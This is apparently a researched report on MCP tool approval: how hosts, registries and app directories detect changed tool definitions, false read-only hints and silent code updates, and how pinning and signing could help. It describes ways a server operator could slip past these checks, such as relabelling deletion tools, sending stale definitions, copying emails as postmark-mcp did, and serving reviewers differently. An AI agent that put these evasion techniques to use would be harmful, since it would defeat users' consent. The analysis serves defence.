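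Several things separate the name "notes" from the code that reads or deletes a note, and each can change on its own. The name identifies an entry, which contains either a launch command or a remote address. The command may fetch a particular version of a package, which brings its own code and dependencies. Once the server is running, it sends its tool definitions. A host could attach the user's approval to any of these:

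| Approval attached to | Changes that bring a new question | Changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Server's name | Someone renames the entry "team-notes" | A new command, address, version, definition or code under "notes" |
| Launch command | Someone edits the command or its arguments | A new release that the same command fetches, or an edited script at the same path |
| Package version | The host is about to start version 1.1 instead of 1.0 | New versions of the packages that 1.0 depends on |
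| Code, including dependencies | Any of the server's program files changes | A change at an online service that the code uses to store the notes |
| Remote address | The entry points to a different address | Anything the operator changes behind the same address |
| Tool definitions | `list_notes` gets a new description or label, or the server adds a tool | New code behind the same definitions |

The host can check the command, the version and the code before it starts the server, but it can compare tool definitions only once the server is running. By then, a local server's program has already run on the user's machine. A definition check would therefore have come too late in the Cursor case, and a substitute program could have passed it by sending the old definitions.

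A host connected to a remote server can check only the server's address and tool definitions, and the operator can replace the code without changing either. Some cryptographic designs try to address this problem.

For a local server, requiring approval of the code catches the most changes, but it would also produce the most prompts. The Corelight server that ran with 15 sets of dependencies in five weeks would have triggered at least 14 new prompts in that time, or nearly three a week. Someone with ten such servers would get about four a day, mostly about updates to packages they had never heard of. Few people could judge those updates sensibly, so a host that showed these prompts would need some other way to assess the updates, such as a review by the company's security team.

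A definition check detects changes only in the fields it covers. MCPProxy's *Tool-Level Quarantine* describes a fingerprint that covers each tool's name, description and input schema but not its hints, so a server could relabel `delete_note` as read-only without changing the fingerprint.

A host can also combine checks. For a local notes server, it could record the command, the exact package version and the tool definitions, and ask for approval again if any of them changed. This would have caught the edited command in Cursor and the move to a new version of postmark-mcp, with far fewer prompts than checking every dependency. The user would still have to decide whether to accept the new version, and for postmark-mcp the prompt would have shown nothing alarming.

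### What the protocol does when tools change

A server can also change its tools without anyone editing the user's configuration. Invariant Labs, a security company, warned in April 2025 that a server could redefine a tool after the user had approved it.

Since the revision of 28 July 2026, a host gets notices of changed tool lists only if it asks for them. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the host opens a stream to the server and lists the kinds of notice it wants. The server replies with the kinds it has agreed to send, omitting any it doesn't support. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that the server then report changes to its tools. Notices help a host keep up with changes on an honest server, but a dishonest operator can withhold them.

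The same revision requires every tool list to include a caching period, called `ttlMs`. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) defines it as the number of milliseconds for which the host may treat its copy of the list as fresh. The specification's examples use 300,000, or five minutes. Before this, a host could not tell a list that changed once a day from one that changed every second, according to Model Context Protocol's proposal for the field. The proposal borrows the idea from web caching. A notice overrides the period, so a host that receives one should immediately treat its copy as out of date.

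The caching period can leave a host relying on an old label even when the server labels its tools correctly. Suppose the host fetches the notes server's list at 10:00 and caches it for five minutes. At 10:02 the operator changes `list_notes` so that it also deletes empty notes, and correctly relabels it as destructive. At 10:03 the agent calls the tool. If the host hasn't been notified of the change, it may still be using the copy from 10:00, in which `list_notes` is read-only. A host that skips the prompt for read-only tools would forward the call, and the new code would delete empty notes without the user's approval. The operator has followed the rules, which allow tools to change before the period ends.

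The server chooses the length of the period, and the caching rules set no maximum. According to Model Context Protocol, the official Python kit caches the list by default and returns the stored copy without contacting the server. A host may also keep using an expired copy if it can't reach the server.

Setting the period to zero shortens the gap between the host's last fetch and the call, but the operator can still change the tool during that gap. Fetching the list more often also isn't enough to detect changes, because a cache is meant to hold the latest definitions. The host must separately keep the definitions that the user approved and compare the new ones with them.

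Two other rules in the July revision make such a comparison easier. Servers should return their tools in a consistent order, so that a fingerprint of the whole list doesn't change when only the order does. The list also can't vary between connections, although it may still depend on the user's permissions. If the user gives the notes server wider access, `delete_note` might legitimately appear for the first time.

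The rules on subscriptions and caching, like those on tools, don't require a host to ask the user again after a change. Model Context Protocol's list of July changes doesn't include such a requirement. The list also doesn't include a proposal to make servers publish a fingerprint for every tool, which was still open in May 2026 according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026).

### When other hosts ask again

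Without a common rule, each host decides which changes require a new approval. VS Code has become more permissive about servers that come with a project. As late as June 2026, its documentation told users that they would have to confirm their trust in a server again after changing its configuration. Under the current security guide, servers in a project's own configuration files inherit the trust that the user gives to the whole project and can then start without a separate prompt. The guide tells users to review the entries first, "including changes made by others". Servers from other sources can still have their own trust prompt.

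By that description, a colleague's edit to the "notes" entry could take effect in VS Code much as it did in Cursor before version 1.3. Cursor treated this as a vulnerability, whereas in VS Code it follows from the documented design. The two cases differ because VS Code asks the user about the project as a whole, while Cursor had asked about one server, so its users could reasonably expect to be asked again if that server's command changed.

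A fair argument for VS Code's approach is that a trusted project can contain other settings that run code, such as tasks and hooks, so a colleague who wanted to run something harmful could often use one of those instead. A separate prompt for MCP entries might then give users too much confidence. But the approach relies on users reading their colleagues' changes before the editor acts on them, and with Cursor's repair, users at least know when there is a change to read.

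VS Code also caches a list of each server's tools. It provides a command to clear this list and recommends using it when a server's tools have changed, which helps only users who already know about the change.

Claude Code asks for approval before it uses a server from a project's shared configuration file, but only in interactive sessions. Automated runs can't show the prompt, so they load these servers without asking. Anthropic's documentation does not specify whether Claude Code asks again after an approved entry is edited. When a server sends notice that its tools have changed, Claude Code fetches the new list automatically, and the documentation does not mention asking for approval again.

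Claude Code can also stop receiving notices for a while. With servers on the July revision, it receives them over a stream that it holds open. If a server's stream keeps closing, as often happens with some kinds of cloud hosting, Claude Code may wait about six hours before reopening it. Until then it uses the tools it last fetched, unless the user reconnects the server. An optional cache, off by default for most users, can also keep a tool list from an earlier session, and Claude Code then doesn't contact the server until the first call.

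In Claude Code, the author of a server can flag a tool so that the user must approve every call, with no option to remember the answer. This prevents an earlier approval from carrying over after the tool changes. The flag would be a sensible precaution for `delete_note`, but it is part of the tool definition, so an operator who rewrites the definition can remove it. A company can impose the same rule on the tools of services connected through Claude's website, and the server's operator can't switch that off.

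Zed, like VS Code, asks the user to trust a project folder, and it remembers the decision between restarts. Servers that the user has installed for all projects start whether or not the user trusts the folder.

GitLab, a software development platform, is unusually explicit about what a standing approval covers. By default, its users approve tools by hand in each session. In the configuration file, they can instead approve particular tools by name or approve "all current and future tools" from a server. If the notes server added a `share_notes` tool on Friday, a user who had approved only `list_notes` by name would be asked about the new tool, but a user with the broader setting would not. If the server changed `list_notes`, the changed tool would run without a new approval under either setting.

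## A census of how registered servers change between versions

Whether a host should ask for approval again after every change depends partly on how often honest servers change. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared the published versions of servers in the official MCP registry and found that about half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertise. Most of these servers had rewritten a short description. The count excludes changes to the tools themselves because the registry doesn't store tool definitions.

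### How the comparison worked

The registry is a directory of servers and doesn't store their code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, each entry gives a server's name, its location (such as an npm package or a remote address), instructions for running it and a description. Each name belongs to a verified GitHub account or web domain, so a stranger would have to take over that account or domain to publish under it.

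Authors can't edit a registry entry after publishing it. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, even correcting a typo requires a new version, so the registry keeps a record of every advertised change.

Kraishan downloaded that history in August 2026. It contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared consecutive versions on their descriptions, packages and remote addresses, and sorted the differences into three types. For the notes server, they might look like this:

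| Type of change | Example | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The author offers a remote version alongside the npm package | 21.0% |
| Breaking | The author withdraws the npm package | 15.7% |
| Silent semantic | The author rewrites the description, or moves the remote version to a different machine | 40.6% |

A server can appear in more than one row. In total, 4,547 servers changed at least once, which is 51.1% of those with more than one published version and 21% of all registered servers. The remaining 12,743 registered servers that had published only one version could not be compared.

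The record counts imply about 51,000 consecutive pairs of versions, but Kraishan reports 37,160 in the comparison and doesn't explain the difference.

### What "silent" means

Kraishan calls a change silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes, even if the server's author hid nothing. Any rewritten description counts, and Kraishan did not separate corrected typos from changes of purpose.

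Rewritten descriptions occurred on 3,242 servers, about 90% of those with a silent change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, points out that the registry limits these descriptions to 100 characters. They are also separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads, so a user's agent may never see them. The 40.6% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often servers change in ways that matter to an approval.

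Address moves are rarer but more serious. Kraishan found 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their registry name while their remote address moved to a different hostname, the part of a web address that identifies the machine. Such a move is the closest thing to a rug pull that the registry data can show. Kraishan believes most of the moves were routine migrations, which seems likely, since developers often change hosting companies. But Kraishan didn't investigate them individually, and a migration looks the same as a takeover in the registry.

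Kraishan also writes that an installed client's traffic goes to the new destination after such a move, but that would be true only if the host looked up the address again. Hosts are not supposed to read the official registry directly, and a host that saved the address in its configuration file would keep contacting the old machine until someone edited the entry. The moves therefore mainly affect new users and hosts that update their entries automatically.

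### Why the median is zero days

Among the servers that changed, the median time from first publication to first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. That follows only if people install servers on the day they first appear. Someone who installs a server three months later reviews a later version, so the early edits no longer matter.

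Many of these quick changes are probably corrections, because the registry requires authors to publish a new version to fix a mistake in an entry. Kraishan's mean of 10.3 days shows that some servers first changed much later.

Bharti followed the same registry for 89 days in 2026 and found that servers change less often as they age. In a group of 5,594 new servers, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 by the tenth. Three quarters of the registry's servers never changed their entries during the study, while the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

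This uneven pattern makes it easy to overestimate how quickly entries go out of date. On a typical day, about 1.5% of servers changed something in their entry. If changes were spread randomly across servers each day, about 36% of servers would have changed within 30 days. Bharti measured only 11.9%, because the same servers kept changing. Over the same period, 3.3% of servers changed their description.

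The registry has also grown quickly since the census. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted 49,562 current entries on 24 October, more than twice Kraishan's August total. Many entries are therefore still in the early period when changes are most common.

### Changes the registry can't show

None of the 72,606 version records contains a tool definition. If the notes server's author added a tool, relabelled `delete_note` as read-only or replaced the code behind `list_notes`, Kraishan's comparison would show no change as long as the entry's description, packages and addresses stayed the same. It would also miss an update like the one to postmark-mcp.

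*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents cope with changing tools, collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and removed another 22.1%. These servers averaged 18 versions each, compared with about three in the registry, so they probably change more than most.

Some changes in a tool's behaviour don't show up even in its definition. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a database server, DBHub, whose version 0.22.2 let a call change the database even in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 refused the same call, although the tool's definition had not changed. Users would have wanted this fix, so a hidden change in behaviour can be harmless.

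A tool's behaviour can also change without a new version. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly called 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, keeping the server versions fixed. Seven tools stopped giving the responses originally recorded, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled. A changed response doesn't necessarily make a tool less safe.

### Silent changes and serious findings

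Kraishan also searched the source code of 14,353 servers for 31 patterns that suggest security weaknesses. Among the 6,699 with more than one version, servers that had changed silently had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding compared with those that had not (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42).

The odds of a serious finding are the number of servers that have one divided by the number that don't. If about 40% of these 6,699 servers had a silent change, as in the larger set, Kraishan's statistics imply that roughly 21% of the servers with a silent change had a serious finding, compared with 8% of the rest. The odds are then about 0.27 and 0.09, a ratio of about three, while the percentages differ by a factor of about 2.5.

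Kraishan suggests that both the silent changes and the security weaknesses reflect an immature development process. Neither is evidence of malice. Of the 1,599 scanned servers with a serious finding, 1,373 had code that appeared to accept network requests without checking who sent them. This usually comes from a careless default setting, and it exposes the server's owner as well as its users.

Age and size could also explain part of the association. In a separate analysis, Kraishan found more serious weaknesses in older projects and in those with more code. Older projects have had more time to change their entries. The ratio of 2.96 isn't adjusted for age, size or the number of versions, so it can't show that silent change itself predicts a weakness.

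The scanner's errors add further uncertainty. Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand and judged 165 to be real, a precision of 0.56. But the sample contained 42 findings of each of seven kinds, regardless of how common each kind was. Only 7 of the command injection findings were real, compared with 30 of the much more common network exposure findings. After correcting for each kind separately, Kraishan estimates that 7.6% of scanned servers have a serious weakness, about two thirds of the 11.1% that the scanner flagged.

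If false alarms were equally common in both groups, removing them would lower the odds ratio only slightly, to about 2.8. But if only half of the findings were real among servers with silent changes, compared with 90% among the others, the ratio would fall to about 1.5. Kraishan didn't report precision separately for the two groups, so the true odds ratio could be well below 2.96.

### No overt tool poisoning

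The scanner found no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers. Kraishan calculates from this that the true share is probably below 0.027%, or about one server in 3,700.

That limit is probably too low. The scanner looks for poisoning in the tool definitions it can extract from source code, and it extracted definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Counting only those repositories raises the limit to about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. Both calculations also assume that the scanner would detect every case. Kraishan could check the scanner's precision for the other seven kinds of weakness, but not for poisoning, because the scanner reported no cases of it.

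The result is still good evidence that obvious copies of published attacks are rare in the registry's public code. It provides little evidence about disguised instructions, and a clean scan in August can't rule out that a description was poisoned later. The result is also weaker evidence about remote servers, because users can't confirm that the operator runs the public code. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) warns that servers in production may differ substantially from their registry listings.

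The absence of poisoning also does not mean that tool descriptions are accurate. Unlike the Fudan team's audit, Kraishan's scanner did not compare them with the code.

### What it would cost to ask again

Suppose a user has ten servers, and the host asks for approval again whenever a server's registry entry changes. If each server is as likely to change as the average server in Bharti's study, independently of the others, an average of 1.2 servers would change in a 30-day period, with a 72% chance that at least one would. Because some servers change repeatedly, users would get about four approval requests a month on average, but many would get none, and a user with one server that changes very often might get dozens.

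That would be a manageable number, but registry entries are the wrong thing to check because they leave out the tools. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) measured how much work it would take to check tool definitions instead. They installed 604 releases of 39 official or popular server packages and compared the definitions before and after 565 updates.

A host that asked about every changed definition would have asked 2,004 times, including 807 times when only the wording had changed. Asking only about changed input schemas would have reduced the total to 1,197. Ameur and colleagues propose a narrower rule, under which the host asks only if the new schema might accept something the old one didn't, and this would have reduced the total to 645. Under each rule, the host would also have asked about 907 newly added tools.

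For the user with ten servers, assume that each server has one update a month, that the updates resemble the average in this study, and that the host asks separately about each tool:

| When the host asks again | Questions a month about existing tools | Questions a month including new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 35 | 52 |
| The input schema changes | 21 | 37 |
| The input schema might accept something new | 11 | 27 |

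One update a month is a cautious assumption, since the packages that Ameur and colleagues considered averaged about two releases a month. The mix of servers affects the number of questions even more than the update rate does. The 337 updates to official servers produced 109 questions about existing tools, while the 228 updates to popular third-party servers produced 1,895. With one update each per month, ten official servers would produce about three such questions a month, and ten popular third-party servers about 83.

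Most of the questions would concern harmless changes. Under the strictest rule in the table, the user would face about 620 questions a year. If one of them concerned a malicious change, a pessimistic assumption for most people, the user would have to notice it among more than 600 about harmless changes. Even the narrow rule would leave about 330 questions a year. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could "still invite rubber-stamping", meaning approval without reading.

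Some honest changes deserve attention. Ameur and colleagues found at least 76 that added or widened an input affecting what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. In one, the server Desktop Commander began letting the agent choose which program interprets its commands. A user who had approved commands for one interpreter might reasonably want to reconsider. But these 76 changes account for only about one in 26 of the questions users would get about existing tools under the strictest rule.

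A host could combine all the changes from one update into a single prompt. The user with ten servers would then see at most ten prompts a month, each covering an average of about five changed or new tools. The user would be interrupted less often but would have just as much to read, and could more easily miss a dangerous change in a long list.

The narrower rule leads to fewer questions because it ignores changes in wording, so it would also miss a description that someone had rewritten to mislead the user or the model. Like any check of tool definitions, all three rules in the table would have missed the postmark-mcp update.

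Asking users again when a server's remote address moves to a new hostname would interrupt them much less often. Kraishan counted 441 such moves over the registry's first eleven months, or about one for every 49 registered servers. Even if the yearly rate were several times higher, a user with ten servers would rarely be asked more than once a year. Kraishan recommends requiring fresh consent for these moves, and users might still read a question that appears so seldom.

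## How app directories check labels and later changes

Few people could sensibly answer hundreds of questions a year about changed tools. A company that runs a directory of servers could check labels and changes once for all its users. Hosts would then have a better reason to trust a server than that somebody installed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all publish rules for such checks, and the rules differ most in how they treat changes made after a server is listed.

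OpenAI began taking developers' submissions to its app directory on 17 December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). ChatGPT and Codex now share the directory. Each listing is called a plugin and can connect to one remote server. Anthropic runs a single directory for all its Claude products, including Claude Code. Microsoft has a registry on the user's own computer, which agents use to find available servers. Microsoft still describes it as prerelease software.

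### Which labels a listing needs

OpenAI requires three of the four hints on every tool and leaves the idempotent hint optional. According to *MCP submission blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the submission form rejects a tool unless all three are set to true or false. The developer must also justify each value in writing, but the justification can't override the label. If the notes server wrongly labels `list_notes` as not read-only, the developer must correct the label on the server and have OpenAI rescan it.

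OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists hints that don't match a tool's behaviour as a common reason for rejecting a submission. Under the guidelines in OpenAI's *Plugins*, hidden behaviour can also get a developer removed.

The guidelines also settle some questions that the protocol leaves open. A tool that uploads files must be labelled as a write action, so the PDF converter in the Fudan audit could not be labelled read-only. Sending a message that can't be recalled counts as destructive. A tool that writes logs isn't read-only either, but this criterion is hard to take literally because nearly every online service logs its requests. Web search counts as read-only, so a tool with that label could still leak a private note through a search query.

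Anthropic requires each tool to have a title and whichever of the read-only and destructive hints applies. Its directory policy also requires descriptions to "precisely match actual functionality" and not promise features that the tool lacks. That would rule out the trading tool with the missing confirmation prompt, though the directory would refuse it anyway because it bars financial transactions. A `delete_note` tool labelled read-only would break the rule on hints, but Anthropic's review criteria, unlike OpenAI's, don't list false hints as a separate reason for rejection.

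Anthropic also rejects tools that mix reading and writing. Suppose the notes server had a single tool, `manage_notes`, whose argument could be "list" or "delete". No read-only label could be right for both uses, and a user who chose "always allow" while listing notes would also have approved deletion. Separate tools for listing and deleting can each be labeled correctly and approved separately.

Microsoft's registration guides don't require hints. The sample in *Register an MCP server from an app with package identity* declares three tools, none with a hint.

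### Who tests the tools

Before OpenAI reviews a plugin, the developer must prove their identity and their control of the server's domain. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* also requires a video, a test account with sample data, five cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it shouldn't. In OpenAI's sample submission, which is for a notes plugin, one of the three negative cases is a request to delete all the user's notes. A review team tests each plugin with the developer's material, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone runs every tool and compares its effects with its hints.

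Anthropic asks developers to confirm that they have run every tool themselves. It then scans the server automatically and, by default, lists it as a "Community" connector. Some connectors that seem especially useful also get a slower "Verified" review, in which reviewers test whether each tool works. Anthropic warns that this review "isn't a security audit". An earlier wording, in *Connector verification*, described the review as covering "quality and security", while the current page refers to quality and compatibility.

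Microsoft's approach relies more on knowing who published the software. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025), it announced that servers in the Windows registry would need signed code, declared privileges and security testing of their interfaces, but said these requirements might change. Signing identifies a program's publisher and lets Microsoft block the program later, but it doesn't show that `delete_note` is labeled correctly. The current registration guides explain how to sign and package a server but don't mention anyone testing whether its tools match their descriptions.

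A functional test should catch the mislabelled `delete_note`, because the note disappears from the test account. It is less likely to catch a `list_notes` that deletes only empty notes, because the developer provides the sample data and may not have included an empty note. A dishonest developer also knows which account the reviewers will use, so the server could behave properly for that account and differently for others. These tests are good at finding labels that someone copied and forgot to edit, which may be most of the false ones, but much worse at catching deliberate lies.

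Very little published evidence shows how often these checks find problems. Anthropic attributes 30% of rejections to missing hints, which appears to be the only such figure any of the three companies has published. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of submissions or rejections, and the figure covers missing hints, not false ones. It may be out of date, because it refers to an older version of the directory policy and the submission portal now flags missing hints before the developer submits.

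OpenAI calls incorrect or missing labels "a common cause of rejection" but gives no number. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a letter rejecting a plugin because its hints didn't seem to match its tools' behaviour. The letter also includes a request to make sure no hint is blank, so even this rejection might have involved a missing label. No figures were found for removals or for listed apps with false labels.

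### How a reviewed label affects the prompt

Claude can run a tool labelled read-only without asking about each call, and it can require confirmation for one labelled destructive. Whether it asks also depends on the user's settings, the organisation's settings and the conversation's permission mode. Tools from Community and Verified connectors run in the same way, so a read-only label checked only by an automatic scan can apparently let a tool run without confirmation, just as a label tested by a reviewer can.

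OpenAI tells developers to label write actions so that the host can ask for confirmation. Its directory rules don't specify exactly when ChatGPT asks for confirmation when using a published plugin, but in developer mode, as described earlier, a read-only label avoids the default prompt. In 2025, Microsoft planned to have Windows users approve each combination of host and tool. That design doesn't depend on labels, but a user who approved `list_notes` once would still be relying on the tool not to change.

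### When a listed tool changes

OpenAI's directory stores tool definitions, unlike the official MCP registry. OpenAI scans each published server daily and compares its tools with the stored copies. If a definition has changed, users keep the old one until the new one passes automated checks. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes, and a deleted tool disappears as soon as a scan finds it missing.

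This "continuous review" is looser than the older process, which another OpenAI page still describes. Under that process, the developer had to submit a new version of the plugin and wait for approval. Now a changed label can reach users without a person at OpenAI reviewing it. The review team gets involved if a developer appeals a failed check, so reviewers are more likely to see changes that failed than changes that passed. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the automated checks run the tool. A check that only read the definition might flag a tool called `delete_note` that had been relabelled read-only, but it would have no basis for flagging the same change to `tidy_notes`.

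Anthropic doesn't freeze tool definitions. According to *Manage your listing after publishing*, a developer can add, change or remove tools without resubmitting the server, there is "no scheduled re-review", and Claude uses the new tools from the next connection. The directory policy does provide for ongoing reviews, but neither developers nor users can be sure one will happen. Anthropic is stricter about the listing's text. A reviewer must approve a new tagline before it appears, but a new label on `delete_note` needs no approval.

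On Windows, a packaged server comes with a manifest, a file that lists its tools. Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* requires the tools the server reports when it runs to match this list exactly. If they don't, Windows no longer runs the server in its default mode. The rule forbids changing tools, descriptions or schemas while the server is running. It doesn't mention hints, but requiring the whole list to match seems to cover them.

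Three changes to the notes server would have these results:

| Change after listing | ChatGPT and Codex | Claude | Windows (packaged local server) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_note` gets a false read-only label | The old label stays until the new one passes automated checks | The new label applies from the next connection | The server stops running in default mode unless its manifest changes too |
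| The server adds `share_notes` | The tool is unavailable until it passes automated checks | The tool is available from the next connection | The server stops running in default mode unless its manifest changes too |
| `list_notes` starts deleting notes, with the same definition | The new code runs at once | The new code runs at once | The new code runs once the user has the new release |

The Windows freeze lasts only for one release. A publisher can issue a new package that changes both the manifest and the server, and the two will still match. Microsoft's guides don't describe a review of the new package.

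Freezing a definition can also preserve an outdated label, much as caching can. If the operator makes `list_notes` delete empty notes and relabels it as destructive, the old label stays in place until a scan picks up the new one and it passes the checks. OpenAI gives no estimate of how long an update takes, though the operator can shorten the delay by requesting a scan immediately. A better solution is to leave `list_notes` unchanged and put the deletion in a new tool, because nobody can call that tool until its label passes the checks.

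### The code behind a frozen definition

The last row of the table shows the main limit of directory review. OpenAI acknowledges that it keeps the definition but no copy of the server's code, and that changes to the server "take effect before a scan can discover or approve them". If a remote email server began copying messages to its operator, as postmark-mcp did, a later scan would find the same definition that OpenAI had reviewed. A user report might prompt OpenAI to investigate, and OpenAI can remove a plugin without notice, but someone would first have to discover the copying.

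OpenAI does restrict where the code can run. A developer who wants to move a server to a different hostname must submit a new plugin and go through review again. This is stricter than the fresh consent that Kraishan recommended for such moves. The rule would stop a buyer from redirecting the notes plugin to another company's address, but it wouldn't affect a buyer who took over the existing address along with the business.

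Windows adds a restriction that holds even when the label is false. By default, a packaged server runs under a separate account and can't open the user's files without permission. If the notes were in the user's Documents folder, a mislabelled `delete_note` couldn't touch them until the user had granted access to that folder. However, Windows applies this permission to the host rather than to the individual server. A user who grants access for a trustworthy photo organiser also gives it to the notes server if both work through the same host. A server restricted this way can still reach the internet, so the restriction would not have kept postmark-mcp from copying emails.

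### What administrators can control

The owner of an organisation that uses Claude can set a connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", either individually or in groups, such as read-only tools and tools that write or delete. Individual users can't override these settings. Anthropic's submission portal forms similar groups from the hints. If the owner's settings page also uses the hints, a `delete_note` tool falsely labelled as read-only would appear in the read-only group, and an owner who allowed that group and blocked the other would approve deletion for the entire organisation. Setting each tool individually avoids this if the tool's name is accurate.

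Windows administrators can turn connectors off, control access to the registry and decide which machines may relax the security checks, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). They can also log the traffic between hosts and servers. A log might help them work out afterwards when a tool changed, but they would have to look for the change themselves.

None of the three companies' directory documents mentions an alert to administrators when a listed tool changes. OpenAI does give the plugin's developer a screen that shows the definition in use and the update OpenAI is holding back, which is roughly what a security team would want to see.

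### Servers added by hand

All three companies let people use servers that nobody has reviewed. ChatGPT users can connect a server in developer mode, where pressing "Refresh" loads whatever definitions the server currently sends. OpenAI also directs businesses to custom connections for servers that only their staff will use. Claude users can add custom connectors on every plan, but only one on the free plan.

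On Windows, a developer can relax the default checks, and a setting lets unpackaged servers run with fewer protections. Remote servers must be registered by hand. Microsoft's instructions ask only for the server's address, so Windows apparently has no manifest to compare with the tools that a remote server reports.

Directories review a server's listing, but people can also use the server without the listing. Anyone who has the address of a server in Anthropic's directory can add the server as a custom connector. If OpenAI holds back a false label on `delete_note`, another host that connects directly to the notes server still receives the label.

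## Signed definitions, behaviour tests and approvals tied to the exact action

A user who connects to a server directly gets none of the checks that an app directory makes. Protection then has to come from the host, or from something between the host and the server. The simplest defence is pinning, in which the host records what the user approved and stops if the server presents anything different.

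### Pinning a definition by its fingerprint

When the user approves `list_notes` on Monday, the host writes out the tool's name, description, input schema and hints in a fixed layout, with the fields in alphabetical order, because two copies of the same definition can differ in order and spacing. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of that text, and saves it with the approval. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a 64-character fingerprint, however long the definition is, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same fingerprint.

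Each time it connects, the host fetches the definition, recalculates its fingerprint and compares it with the earlier one. The saved approval remains valid if the two match; otherwise the host blocks the tool and asks the user to approve it again. Switching one hint from false to true or correcting a comma in the description completely changes the fingerprint.

The fingerprint shows that something changed but not what, so the host should also keep the approved text and show the user both versions. A new tool such as `share_notes` has no saved fingerprint, so the host should treat it as unapproved. The host has to check every list it fetches during a session, because a server can send new definitions after the connection opens.

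If a tool's label was false from the start, pinning preserves it, and the host will flag the author's later correction as a change. A pinning check would also have accepted the malicious version of postmark-mcp, because the tool's definition never changed.

The host can also pin a server's code if the server runs on the user's own machine. *MCP-38* recommends signed definitions, proof of identity from both sides, and content-addressed packages, which a host requests by a fingerprint of their contents rather than by name. The host can't fingerprint a remote server's code because the server never sends it.

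### Signatures, versions and declared permissions

A fingerprint doesn't show who wrote the definition. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed adding a signature, a version number and a list of permissions. (ETDI stands for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface.) The tool's provider signs the whole definition with a private key, and the host checks the signature with the provider's public key. If someone else has altered the definition, the check fails. The host then consults its record of what the user approved:

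| Definition the server sends | What the host does |
|---|---|
| A tool the user has never approved | Asks the user |
| The approved version, with the same fingerprint | Accepts it |
| The approved version number, with a different fingerprint | Logs tampering and asks the user |
| A newer version | Asks the user |
| An older version | Logs a warning and follows its own policy |

The third row catches a provider who edits a definition without changing the version number. The signature is still valid, so the change must have come from the provider or someone with the provider's key. The last row is weaker because, in the published pseudocode, a host with no policy on older versions would accept the old definition and save it as the approved one. An older version may declare wider permissions or contain a fault that the provider has since fixed, so it would be safer to ask about it too.

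The permissions are often OAuth scopes. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one service access to their account at another, and a scope is one named part of that access, such as reading notes. If the service that stores the notes checks scopes, a tool with only a reading scope can't delete anything there. An identity service can issue the scopes for one version of a tool and withdraw them after an incident.

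Bhatt and colleagues illustrate a rug pull with a wallpaper tool. After the user approves version 1.0, the provider keeps the version number but changes the code so that the tool also searches the Documents folder and uploads financial files. To counter this, an ETDI definition can include a fingerprint of the tool's API contract, which is a formal description of the requests its backend accepts. Any change to the contract then requires a new version and a new approval.

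But the provider could add the search without changing the contract, and the provider itself computes and signs that fingerprint. The signature would be valid, the definition would match the user's record, and no prompt would appear. OAuth wouldn't help either, because reading files on the user's own disk involves no scope check. ETDI stops rug pulls that alter the definition, the contract or the permissions, which is narrower protection than the ETDI paper suggests.

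A signature also doesn't prove that the provider runs the server. Anyone can copy a signed definition along with its signature, and the basic scheme doesn't tie the definition to the machine that sends it. Bhatt and colleagues published working code but no measurements, so it isn't known how often ETDI would ask users to approve a new version.

### A signed clearance and a list of allowed tools

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) starts with whether the host should use a server at all. Metere wanted the agent product Enclawed to use Google's Gmail server without giving the model every tool the server offers.

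The server publishes a small signed document, called a clearance, at a fixed address on its own site. The clearance names the server and its publisher and gives the most sensitive class of data that the server may handle, on a scale that starts at "public". Before the first call, the host checks that:

- it knows the key that signed the clearance, and the key hasn't expired;
- the owner of that key has authority to vouch for this level of sensitivity;
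- the signature matches the document;
- the level is high enough for the data the agent will send;
- the server's address is on the clearance's list of permitted addresses, if it has one.

In strict mode, the host refuses a server that fails any of these checks. In open mode, it warns and leaves the decision to whoever runs the host.

Even after passing the checks, a tool is available only if it is on the closed list of allowed tools that the host's operator writes for each server. If the list for the notes server contains only `list_notes`, the host refuses a call to `delete_note` before it reaches the network, however that tool is labelled. It would also refuse `share_notes` when that tool appeared on Friday. The list is an improvement on a standing approval for all of a server's current and future tools.

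The host logs its decisions, and each log entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can alter or remove an old entry undetected. After an incident, an investigator could use the log to establish which servers the host had admitted and which tools it had refused, but not what a server's code did with the calls that the host allowed.

Metere had a small language model invent 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list and forge 14,378 clearances, and the host refused them all. This result is reassuring about the software but is little evidence about the design, because the list accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key. Only a programming error could have produced a different result. Metere's tests did find one real weakness in an earlier version, which would accept a valid clearance from the wrong address.

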